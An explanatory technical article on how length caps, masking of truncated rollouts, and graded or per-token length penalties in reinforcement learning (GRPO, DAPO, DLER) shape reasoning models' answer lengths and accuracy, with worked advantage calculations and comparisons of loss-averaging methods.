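# Length caps, masking and length penalties in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

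## Why training runs have a length limit and what happens when it is reached

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it gives an answer. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Attempts vary enormously in length and some would never end, so developers set a maximum length, called the cap, for every training run. They can score an attempt that reaches the cap as a failure, leave it out of the update, or start to penalize length before the cap, and these choices affect what the model learns in different ways.

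### Tokens, rollouts and checked answers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of longer ones. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software randomly draws one using those probabilities. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end. An answer generated this way during training, including its working, is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different rollouts. If a rollout reaches the length cap before the end token appears, the software stops generating, possibly mid-sentence, and the result is called a truncated rollout.

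*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on raw text. The other two are imitation of example answers and training on human preferences. "Verifiable" means that a program can check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the standard arrangement. On a mathematics problem, the model puts its final answer in a box and a rule compares it with the known answer. On a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against test cases. A second reward covers formatting, but the reasoning itself is not graded. Trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and its responses grew steadily longer, although no part of the reward depended on length.

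### From scores to updates

Most of the experiments on length use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the software samples a group of rollouts and compares them with one another. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 with a cap of only 1,024 tokens; DeepSeek-R1-Zero used groups of 16 and a cap of 32,768. Each rollout $i$ has a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

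$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the $G$ rollouts in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage means that the rollout beat its group's average, and the update makes it more likely. A negative advantage makes it less likely. Suppose a group of four contains one right answer with reward 1 and three wrong ones with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

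Under this calculation, a reward of zero acts as a penalty whenever another rollout in the group scores higher. (Some teams score wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which gives the same advantages in the example.) The same advantage applies to every token in a rollout, so if a rollout goes well for 9,000 tokens and then fails, the update makes all 9,000 less likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if every rollout in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, even if all the answers were wrong.

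Nearly every experiment on length also uses clipping, which limits the size of an update. The algorithm compares a token's new probability with its probability when the rollout was sampled. Once the ratio leaves a set band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a widely copied open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, noticed that this band restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token with probability 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. The team therefore raised the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower bound unchanged.

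Their reason was entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and so how varied its rollouts are. In their first runs, entropy fell quickly and the rollouts in some groups became almost identical. Such rollouts tend to earn identical scores, which leaves nothing to compare. Too much entropy is also a problem because it tends to come with gibberish and repetition.

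Dynamic sampling discards questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, since these groups are uninformative, and samples other questions until the batch is full. Length rules can create such groups. *DLER* (2025) reports many questions on which all 16 rollouts scored zero, mainly because all 16 had run over the limit.

The way the loss, the quantity that an update reduces, combines rollouts of different lengths can also affect how long answers become. GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so every answer counts equally. If two wrong rollouts have the same advantage, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the weight in the update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that the update therefore favours short answers among right ones and long answers among wrong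 ones, because a longer wrong answer is penalised less per token. This may explain part of the growth in length that observers had taken for deeper thinking. When the same paper removed the division by answer length, along with the division by standard deviation, wrong answers on its test sets became substantially shorter.

Yu and colleagues chose the other common option and averaged over all tokens, so that a long stretch of gibberish receives the full penalty. This also has a side effect, which *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) describes as a coupling of sign and length. If the wrong answers in a batch are longer than the right ones, they supply more tokens, and the negative part of the update outweighs the positive. Both ways of averaging can therefore affect length even without an explicit length rule, and two experiments with the same rule can differ for this reason alone.

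### Why there is a cap

One reason to limit length is that a rollout takes up more of the processor's memory the longer it runs, because the model keeps intermediate results for every token so far. According to *Seer* (2025), the system may suspend or delay requests when memory runs short, and extremely long requests can end up blocked.

Waiting is usually the larger problem. In the common synchronous set-up, the model cannot be updated until the last rollout of the batch has ended, and lengths are very uneven. *APRIL* (2025) found that more than half of rollouts end within a few thousand tokens, while a few run almost to the limit of 32,768. *BatchGen* (2026) reports traces from a set-up with 256 rollouts per round, in which the last eight or fewer (at most 3%) had each passed 40,000 tokens and took between 30% and 80% of the generation time. Most of the hardware idles while these rollouts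 finish. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured idle time at up to 30% of total run time on a database-query task and 13% to 15% on mathematics problems. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) found that generation takes 64% to 82% of each training round and that its share rises with the maximum length.

Training systems can also reduce waiting without a tight cap. The system that Jacob and colleagues built starts training on finished rollouts while longer ones are still running, which makes it up to 36% faster without cutting any rollouts short. This reduces the delay from long rollouts but doesn't stop a rollout that would otherwise never end.

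Some rollouts get stuck repeating the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. On AIME problems, a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the larger model whose answers it was trained on. The small model looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. In one trace, the model correctly counted the ways to pair letters into two-letter words, then kept rederiving that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated one sentence about this without ever moving on. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, including commercial ones.

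The percentages from Pipis and colleagues are for software that always picks the most probable token. Looping largely disappears with more randomness, which training runs use (DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained at a setting where Pipis and colleagues saw little looping). The rate of looping in training is therefore probably far below 30%. Some loops still occur, though. Yu and colleagues report that the excessively long rollouts in their own runs often contained gibberish and repeated words.

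### Sound argument or loop

When a rollout hits the cap, the checker receives a text without a final answer, whether the model was two steps from a correct proof or had been repeating itself for 10,000 tokens. *PAEC* (2026), which used a fairly short cap, reports that its checker could not reliably give credit to truncated answers even when the partial reasoning was useful. About a tenth of its rollouts were truncated at the start of training, and fewer were truncated later.

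The evidence is mixed on whether truncated rollouts are mostly loops or reasoning worth finishing. DeepSeek-AI doubled the cap for DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 training steps, and both answer length and scores jumped. If everything beyond the old cap had been loops, the extra room would have made the loops longer without improving scores. This suggests that some of the truncated rollouts were worth finishing, but a before-and-after comparison within one run cannot show how many. *DORA* (2026), a paper on training systems, goes further and calls the longest rollouts indispensable because they carry rich learning signals.

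*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports contrary evidence. On hard problems, the answers of Nemotron-4B, a small model, fell into two groups. Those that ended within 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time. The rest ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, and only 0.6% of them were right. For a model like that, a cap at 10,000 tokens would cut off almost no correct answers. The share of truncated rollouts that would have reached a correct answer evidently depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and where the cap sits, so a developer who treats all truncated rollouts the same way is making an assumption about that share.

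A zero-reward cutoff gives a rollout that exceeds the cap the same reward as a wrong answer, whatever the rollout contains. This assumes that such rollouts are mostly stuck in loops. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses a reward of 1 for an answer that is correct and within the limit, and 0 otherwise. Masking, also called overlong filtering, avoids the assumption by leaving truncated rollouts out of the update. A graded overlong penalty begins a set distance before the cap, in a stretch called the buffer, and grows with each further token. A per-token penalty applies from the first token and is proportional to length.

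*FrogNano* (2026), which trains a model on programming tasks, takes a hybrid approach, giving half the reward to a rollout that solved the task but hit a limit on length, turns or time. This is possible because the programming work can be complete even if the model never ends the rollout itself, whereas a mathematics rollout that stops before its boxed answer leaves no comparable result to check.

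### Free tokens

The choice among these rules affects how many tokens the model learns to use, as well as the cost of training. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the model has no incentive to save tokens. Under a cap of 20,000 tokens with no other length penalty, a correct answer earns the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 19,000. If another 10,000 tokens of checking fit under the cap and raise the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point, using them increases the expected reward. Only the length rule makes the reward depend on token use, so it is the only part of the reward that could teach the model to stop on its own when further work isn't worth the extra tokens, or to keep within a limit without being forced to.

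A model trained without a length penalty does not always write longer answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings and tracked the length of its answers. With plain GRPO and no length penalty, the answers shrank almost to nothing because terse guesses earned the reward just as well. When the developers added a reward for good intermediate steps, still with no length penalty, the answers grew without bound because writing more now raised the score.

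## The rules defined and applied to the same eight answers

Suppose a model attempts one mathematics question eight times under a cap of 20,480 tokens, the cap in *DAPO*. Four attempts reach the correct answer, after 4,000, 9,000, 15,000 and 18,432 tokens. Two reach a wrong answer, after 8,000 and 12,000. The other two hit the cap before answering. Each length rule rewards this group differently. Because advantages are relative to the group's average reward, a rule that changes only the rewards of the two truncated attempts still changes the advantages of the other six.

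### The four rules as formulas

Let $c_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ gives the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, let $L_i$ be its length in tokens, and let $C$ be the cap. The zero-reward cutoff is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if the rollout ends by itself within } C \text{ tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Developers often end up with this rule without choosing it, because a checker that finds no final answer marks the rollout wrong. *DAPO* describes a punitive reward for truncated rollouts as the default. The cutoff needs separate code only where rollouts can continue past the limit for earning reward. A rollout that ends past that limit earns nothing, even if its answer is correct.

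Masking keeps these rewards but multiplies a truncated rollout's contribution to the loss by zero. The update can then change the probability of that rollout's tokens only through the other rollouts' contributions.

For the graded overlong penalty, *DAPO* scores a correct answer +1 and anything else −1, and then adds a term that depends on length:

$$R_{\text{length}}(L) = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-L}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}} < L \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

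Here $L_{\max}$ is the cap of 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the buffer of 4,096. The first 16,384 tokens carry no penalty. Each token after that lowers the reward by 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, so the deduction reaches 1 at the cap. The correct answer of 18,432 tokens ends halfway through the buffer, so its reward falls from 1 to 0.5. A truncated rollout gets −1 for having no correct answer and another −1 for its length, for a total of −2.

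The per-token penalty is

$$r_i = c_i - \lambda\,\frac{L_i}{C}$$

where $\lambda$ is the deduction at full length. The example uses $\lambda = 0.2$, so each token costs about 0.00001 from the first one onward. Relative to the gap between a right and a wrong answer (2 points under the graded rule, 1 point here), a token inside the buffer costs 12.5 times as much as a token under this per-token penalty.

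The scale for correctness matters as well as the size of the deduction. With scores of +1 and −1, a correct answer that ends right at the cap still earns 0, which beats the −1 of a short wrong answer. If correctness were scored 1 or 0 with the same length term, both answers would earn 0. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training library, avoids this tie by rescaling rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to +1. A comment in that configuration describes the penalty setting of 1.0 as a deduction per excess token, but in the formula above, 1.0 is the deduction for the whole buffer. With the per-token penalty, every correct answer outscores every wrong one, whatever their lengths, as long as $\lambda$ stays below 1.

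Developers also choose how much of the allowance the buffer takes up. In *DAPO* it is the last fifth. In *ReSPO*, a method for reusing rollouts over several updates, Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the same 4,096-token buffer but a cap of only 8,192 tokens. The deduction therefore started halfway to the cap, which made the rule closer to a per-token penalty. A correct answer of 6,144 tokens lost half a point.

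### The advantages in the example group

The advantages below come from the formula in the previous section.

| Rollout | Zero-reward cutoff | Masking, average recomputed | Graded overlong penalty | Per-token penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | +1.00 | +0.71 | +1.05 | +1.14 |
| Correct, 9,000 | +1.00 | +0.71 | +1.05 | +1.04 |
| Correct, 15,000 | +1.00 | +0.71 | +1.05 | +0.93 |
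| Correct, 18,432 | +1.00 | +0.71 | +0.65 | +0.87 |
| Wrong, 8,000 | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.55 | −0.86 |
| Wrong, 12,000 | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.55 | −0.93 |
| Truncated, 20,480 (each of two) | −1.00 | none | −1.35 | −1.09 |

Implementations differ slightly in how they compute the standard deviation. The code that Chen and colleagues describe uses the sample version, which divides by the number of rollouts minus one. That would shrink the advantages of a group of eight by about 6% without changing their order or sign.

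Under the cutoff, the correct answers of 4,000 and 18,432 tokens both get an advantage of +1, while a truncated rollout gets −1, the same as a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens. The advantages have these values because half the group is correct. In general, if $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, *Balanced Aggregation* gives the advantage of a correct one as $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and that of any other as $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. A single success among eight would get +2.65, and each of the seven failures −0.38.

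The values in the masking column depend on whether the software averages over all eight rollouts and then drops the truncated two from the loss, or drops them first and averages over the remaining six. *DAPO* describes its filter as masking the loss, and its formula for the advantage averages over the whole group, which suggests that the truncated rollouts still count in the average. In that case the six finished rollouts keep their advantages of +1 and −1, but four are positive and only two are negative, so they no longer sum to zero. If the software averages over only the six, the correct answers get +0.71 and the wrong ones −1.41, which do sum to zero.

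*EviRover* (2026), which trains a model to find small details in images, explains why this matters. An outside tool that should outline the object in the image sometimes returned nothing. Scoring such a rollout zero would have changed the group's mean and so shifted the advantage of every other rollout for that question, so *EviRover* scored it from a cruder outline instead. Truncated rollouts have the same effect when they stay in the average. They give both correct and wrong answers higher advantages than those answers would get among finished rollouts alone.

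The choice matters most on hard questions. Suppose one rollout is correct and the other seven hit the cap. If the average covers all eight, masking leaves the correct rollout with an advantage of +2.65. If the software recomputes the average after masking, the correct rollout is the only one left, so its reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from it.

The graded penalty separates the truncated rollouts from the wrong answers, as intended, but it also weakens the punishment for wrong answers. The two rewards of −2 lower the group's mean from 0 to about −0.31 and raise the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.25, so a wrong answer gets −0.55 instead of the −1 it would get under the cutoff.

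Under the per-token penalty, every difference in length changes the reward, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ length matters much less than correctness. The rewards for the shortest and longest correct answers differ by 0.27, while those for the longest correct answer and the shorter wrong one differ by 1.73.

That ratio depends on how many rollouts succeed. Suppose a group has three correct answers that end before the buffer, the correct one of 18,432 tokens and one short wrong answer. Under the graded penalty, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and −1. Their mean is 0.5, so the longest correct answer has zero advantage and the update doesn't push its probability up or down. Its advantage would be positive if the group had a second wrong answer and negative if it had none. The effect of the update on the same correct rollout therefore depends on how the model did on its other attempts.

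### Groups with no right answers or no wrong ones

If all eight rollouts hit the cap, none of the rules produces a training signal. The cutoff gives all of them 0, the graded penalty gives all of them −2, and the per-token penalty gives all of them −0.2, so every reward equals the group average. Masking removes the whole group. If a model never finishes a certain kind of question within the cap, training on those questions can't teach it to finish under any of the four rules, however large the penalty.

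A group can also contain no correct answers but some that finished, such as the two wrong answers and two truncated rollouts from the example. Under the cutoff all four get a reward of 0, and under masking the two wrong answers get equal rewards, so neither rule reinforces anything. The graded penalty gives rewards of −1, −1, −2 and −2, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1, the same as a correct answer got under the cutoff. The per-token penalty gives an advantage of +1.33 to the wrong answer of 8,000 tokens and +0.60 to the one of 12,000 tokens. On questions that the model can't solve, both length penalties therefore reinforce wrong answers for ending sooner. This may be useful if the model would otherwise loop, but it also reinforces giving up.

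When all rollouts are correct and end before the buffer, the cutoff, masking and the graded penalty give them identical rewards, and the update ignores the group. Only the per-token penalty acts. Its strength in such a group doesn't depend on $\lambda$. Since every $c_i$ is 1, subtracting the mean leaves only the length term, and the standard deviation contains the same factor:

$$A_i = \frac{-\frac{\lambda}{C}\,(L_i-\bar L)}{\frac{\lambda}{C}\,\text{std}(L)} = -\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\text{std}(L)}$$

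where $\bar L$ is the average length. For the four correct answers in the example, the average is 11,608 tokens and the standard deviation about 5,540. The advantages are +1.37, +0.47, −0.61 and −1.23. They are the same whether the full-length deduction is 0.2 or 0.002. A developer who picks a tiny penalty so that length will only break ties gets an update about as strong as the one that separates right from wrong in the mixed group, as soon as every answer is right.

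The advantages shrink when the penalty is extremely small, because the code that Chen and colleagues describe adds one millionth to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero when all rewards are identical. In this group, the full-length deduction would have to be about three millionths for the addition to halve the advantages. Removing the division has a larger effect, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends it for other reasons. The longest correct answer then gets −0.067 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and a tenth of that at $\lambda = 0.02$, so the size of the penalty matters again.

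The graded penalty has the same problem once a correct answer enters the buffer. In a group of only the four correct answers, the 18,432-token answer receives −1.73 and the other three receive +0.58. If it had gone only one token into the buffer, it would still have received almost exactly −1.73, because the division scales deductions of 1/4,096 and 1/2 to almost the same size. So when only one rollout in an all-correct group enters the buffer, the graded penalty acts as an abrupt limit at 16,384 tokens.

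Dynamic sampling determines whether such groups reach the update. The version in *DAPO* filters by correctness alone, so neither length penalty can shorten the answers to questions that the model always gets right. *DAPO* also reports that the share of such questions rises during training, so length penalties affect fewer and fewer questions. The filter also removes the positive advantages that short wrong answers would otherwise get in all-wrong groups. In this example, an all-truncated group takes 163,840 tokens to generate and contributes nothing to the update.

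Other software lets the developer choose what the filter compares. The example configuration in nano-verl's *Recipe*, a guide to this kind of training, filters groups by accuracy but lists the score and the final reward as alternatives. If the final reward includes the length deduction, filtering on it would keep an all-correct group whose answers differ in length. NVIDIA's configuration keeps groups with a nonzero standard deviation, so whether it keeps that group depends on whether the software subtracts the length penalty before filtering. Two teams can therefore report the same per-token penalty but differ in whether they train on length for easy questions.

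Masking can leave groups with no learning signal even with dynamic sampling. If four rollouts are correct and four hit the cap, the group passes a filter that counts correct answers. If the software then drops the four truncated rollouts and recomputes the average, the remaining four have identical rewards and all the advantages are zero.

### How averaging changes the punishment of a long failure

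The effect of any length rule also depends on how the loss averages over tokens. The original GRPO averages within each answer, so each token of the 4,000-token answer gets 1/4,000 of that answer's weight, and each token of a truncated rollout gets 1/20,480. Under the cutoff, the two rollouts have advantages of +1 and −1, but each token in the short correct answer has about five times as much weight as each token in the truncated one.

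The graded penalty offsets only part of this dilution. It gives a truncated rollout −1.35, or about −0.000066 per token, while the wrong answer of 8,000 tokens gets −0.55, or about −0.000069 per token. Each token in the truncated rollout is therefore still pushed down slightly less than each token in the wrong answer, which is less than half as long.

*DAPO* reports that averaging per answer led to an unhealthy rise in response length. Switching the recipe to averaging over all tokens raised the 2024 AIME score by only one point, from 41 to 42, but the team found that it also made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, citing *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, says the company's training library has also dropped the division by answer length.

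*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, takes the opposite view. It argues that averaging over all tokens lets long responses dominate the loss and rewards length regardless of correctness, and it recommends averaging per answer to remove the bias. Long responses do dominate the loss, but it doesn't follow from the formula that length is rewarded regardless of correctness. Averaging over all tokens multiplies every advantage by the length of its rollout, which increases both the reward for a long correct answer and the punishment for a long failure. Whether the result favours length depends on whether long correct answers or long failures are more common.

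The derivation in *EviRover* makes this precise. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but after multiplication by length they generally don't:

$$\sum_i L_i A_i = N\,\text{Cov}(L, A)$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when longer rollouts tend to have lower advantages. In the example the four correct answers contain 46,432 tokens, and the wrong and truncated ones contain 60,960. Under the cutoff, the downward part of the update is therefore 31% heavier than the upward part. With the graded penalty, which lowers the advantages of exactly the longest rollouts, it is 60% heavier. A developer who combines that penalty with averaging over all tokens, as *DAPO* does, charges for length twice.

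*EviRover* raises two further objections. The first is that a few very long rollouts can dominate an update. The paper measures this with an effective number of rollouts, $(\sum L_i)^2 / \sum L_i^2$, which is 6.75 for the eight in the example but would be 1.8 if seven had 1,000 tokens each and one had 20,480. The second is that an update with too much downward weight tends to raise entropy, making the model's output more random, because pushing a likely token down spreads its probability over the alternatives. *DAPO*, however, observed entropy rising too fast when it averaged per answer. *DAPO*'s evidence comes from training curves for mathematics, while *EviRover* offers a derivation and is concerned with models that call tools over many turns, so both may be right about their own settings.

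*Balanced Aggregation* compared the options directly. It also proposed a third, which averages over tokens separately within the rollouts that have positive advantages and within those that have negative ones, and then weights the two averages by the number of rollouts on each side:

$$J = \frac{k}{G}\,\text{mean}_{+} + \frac{G-k}{G}\,\text{mean}_{-}$$

Here $k$ is the number of rollouts with positive advantages, and the means run over all tokens on each side. In the example under the cutoff, the upward and downward parts again have equal weight. The truncated pair keeps 67% of the downward part, in proportion to its token count, compared with 50% if the loss were averaged per answer. The formula assumes that rewards take only two values. An appendix extends it to graded rewards by replacing the number of rollouts with the sum of their advantages, so it can be combined with a length penalty.

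The team trained two small models on two sets of mathematics problems, with caps of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and tested them on six benchmarks. Averaging over all tokens gave good peak scores, but they fell more by the end of training than with the other methods. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on the *DAPO* problems, average accuracy at the last step was 43.6% with averaging over all tokens, 44.8% with averaging per answer and 47.0% with the balanced version. The balanced version had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings and was 0.2 points behind averaging per answer in the fourth. Many of the differences are this small, and the results table doesn't include the spread across repeated runs, so the ranking is less certain than the paper suggests when it describes a consistent improvement.

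According to the paper, averaging per answer works worst when lengths vary widely, because it gives long answers too little weight. Averaging over all tokens works worst when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the larger model, had more varied lengths than Qwen3-1.7B and mostly a smaller length gap between wrong and right answers. It generally did better with averaging over all tokens, although on the *DAPO* problems that advantage had disappeared by the last step. Truncated rollouts increase both the variation and the gap, so either method does worse on a group with many of them. Masking reduces the problem by removing them from the loss.

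### The effect of each rule on the next update

The table below leaves out the effects of averaging and assumes that dynamic sampling has not already discarded the group.

| Rule | Makes more likely | Makes less likely | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-reward cutoff | Correct answers within the cap, equally at every length | Wrong answers and truncated rollouts, equally | Differences in length below the cap; groups that are all correct or contain no correct answer |
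| Masking, average recomputed | Correct answers within the cap, equally at every length | Wrong answers that finished | Truncated rollouts; differences in length below the cap; groups whose finished answers are all correct or all wrong |
| Graded overlong penalty | Correct answers, especially those that end before the buffer; wrong answers that finished, if no rollout was correct and others hit the cap | Truncated rollouts most of all; wrong answers in mixed groups; correct answers inside the buffer, if nearly all the others are correct and shorter | Differences in length before the buffer; groups in which every rollout hit the cap |
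| Per-token penalty | Correct answers, the shorter the more; the shortest wrong answers, if no rollout was correct | Wrong and truncated rollouts in mixed groups, the longer the more; the longest correct answers, if all or nearly all are correct | Groups whose rollouts all have the same correctness and the same length, including those in which every rollout hit the cap |

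## Zero reward beyond the limit

If every response over the length cap gets zero reward, the reward for responses near the cap depends partly on luck. Under a cap of 4,000 tokens, a sound argument that takes 4,100 tokens gets zero, just like a response stuck in a loop. If the model happens to phrase the same argument in slightly fewer words, it gets the full reward.

The penalty for running over the cap depends on the rest of the group. If 8 of 16 rollouts succeed, one that runs over gets an advantage of −1. If the other 15 all succeed, it gets −3.87. GRPO therefore penalizes overruns most on the questions that the model answers most reliably, where the reasoning was probably sound. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* similarly argues that the cutoff, combined with GRPO's scaling within the group, can penalize answers that would have been correct but are slightly too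 long.

A tight cap also leaves many questions without a training signal. If 4% of a model's rollouts on a question are correct within the cap, a group of 16 contains no correct rollout about half the time ($0.96^{16} \approx 0.52$). The model might solve the same question on most attempts with a longer cap.

Length doesn't affect the reward below the cap, but some pressure towards brevity remains, because a model that samples its tokens at random can't fix its length in advance. Suppose the cap is 4,000 tokens and the lengths of a model's rollouts on a question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 600. About 16% of the rollouts exceed the cap if the average is 3,400 tokens, but only about 2% do if it is 2,800. A model that already averages 1,500 tokens has practically nothing to gain from further cuts.

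### The three repairs in *DLER*

Earlier methods that used the cutoff tended to lose accuracy. ThinkPrune (Hou et al., 2025) trains in several rounds, tightening the length limit each time, and gives zero reward beyond it. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, the 7-billion-parameter ThinkPrune model averaged 4,188 tokens on five mathematics tests, down from 8,199, but its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.7%.

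*DLER*, a training recipe from NVIDIA, attributes such losses to the update algorithm rather than the cutoff. The team trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training used 40,000 competition problems, 16 rollouts per question and 512 questions per batch. The cap was 4,000 tokens, less than a third of the 13,241 tokens the 7B model averaged on AIME 2024 before training.

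The first problem the team identified is noise. Before training, it measured the variance of the 7B model's advantages under four caps and got 0.40 at 4,000 tokens, 0.32 at 8,000, 0.30 at 12,000 and 0.29 at 16,000. It concluded that tighter caps make the advantages noisier and more biased.

These figures are hard to interpret. Sixteen rewards of 0 or 1 can't have a variance above about 0.27, so 0.40 isn't the variance of the raw rewards. If it describes advantages after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, every group with mixed results has a variance of 1 and every uniform group has a variance of 0, so the average is the share of mixed groups. A share of 40% would fit with the team's other finding that nearly half of all questions had only zeros at the start. On that reading, a tighter cap produces more mixed groups, which is little evidence about the noise within each one. The proof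 in the paper's appendix doesn't resolve this, because it assumes normally distributed rewards and treats a factor as growing with the noise when its own formula shows the factor shrinking.

The experiment is more convincing than the theory. The team still subtracted each group's mean but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. An overrun on a question that the other 15 rollouts solve then counts 1.9 times as much as a failure in an evenly split group, compared with 3.9 times under ordinary GRPO. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under ordinary GRPO as answers got shorter, but with batch-wise scaling it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at roughly the same length.

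The second fix raises the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28, as *DAPO* did. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning and make answers longer. Entropy collapsed with the old bound, but fell at first and then rose with the new one.

The third is dynamic sampling, which discards questions whose 16 responses all received zero reward or all succeeded. The all-zero questions made up nearly half of the total early in training, and the all-success questions later made up nearly 40%.

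The table gives the results for the 7B model. The team allowed up to 32,000 tokens in these tests, so answers could run past 4,000.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9% | 84.4% | 7,461 | 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.9% | 5,199 | 2,058 |
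| Olympiad | 58.2% | 60.5% | 8,837 | 2,592 |
| Average | | | 7,747 | 2,405 |

The gain on AIME is about one more correct answer out of 480 (30 problems, 16 attempts each), so accuracy there barely changed while length fell by three quarters. The 1.5B model's average length fell from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and its accuracy rose on all five tests. Much of the saving came from shorter wrong answers. On AIME, the 7B model's wrong answers shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its correct ones from 245 to 108.

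After training, the 7B model in *DLER* solves some AIME problems far less often than before, but its average for a single attempt doesn't show this because it solves others more reliably. The paper also reports how often at least one of several attempts at a problem is correct. With one attempt, the original and trained models are level. With four, the original reaches 77.8% and the trained model 66.7%. With 16, the original reaches 83.3% and the trained model 75.2%, and the trained model needs 256 attempts to reach 83.3%. *DLER* presents this as a success because those 256 short attempts, run in parallel, take 85 seconds, compared with 221 seconds for the original model's 16 long ones. That is right if the goal is to save time.

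The team also trained a stronger NVIDIA model, Nemotron-8B, with a cap of 6,000 tokens. Average length fell from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens, but accuracy on AIME dropped from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team attributes the drop to the publicly available training problems, which may be too easy for this model. It reports no Nemotron run on the same problems without the cap, so the cap could equally be responsible. Applying only the largest quarter of the weight changes to the original model, scaled to 70%, restored the AIME score at an average length of 3,237 tokens.

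### Does the form of the penalty matter?

The same team also replaced the cutoff with three other length penalties and kept the rest of the recipe. One penalty follows a cosine curve around the target length, and the other two, L1-Max and Laser, come from earlier work. On MATH, AIME and Olympiad, the penalties fell at different points on roughly the same trade-off curve between length and accuracy, and none produced answers that were both shorter and more accurate than the rest. Laser trained with the recipe did better than the published Laser models, which were trained without it.

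*DLER* concludes that the optimization algorithm matters more than the shape of the penalty, and the data support that for this 7B model on mathematics. One practical advantage of the cutoff is that generation can stop at 4,000 tokens, whereas L1-Max and Laser need full-length rollouts to compute their rewards.

The cap can also vary by question. For 150 more steps, the team lowered it to 2,000 tokens for questions the model usually got right and kept it at 4,000 for the rest. The 7B model's average length fell by another 10%, to 2,167 tokens. AIME accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.9%, while accuracy on the other four tests barely changed.

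### Why length fell and then rose

When *DLER* trained without dynamic sampling, the average response length in the training batches settled near 2,000 tokens, half the cap. *DLER* attributes this to easy questions dominating, which makes the model "overfit" to very short answers. With dynamic sampling, the average length fell quickly and then rose gradually towards the cap. The paper's interpretation is that the model first learns to save tokens and then learns to use the full allowance.

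The explanation has a gap, because under this reward a group in which all 16 rollouts succeed adds nothing to the update and so can't push the model towards shorter answers. Such groups still take up places in the batch, so there are fewer informative questions and each update is noisier. That might well keep a model stuck at 2,000 tokens, but it's a different mechanism from overfitting to easy questions.

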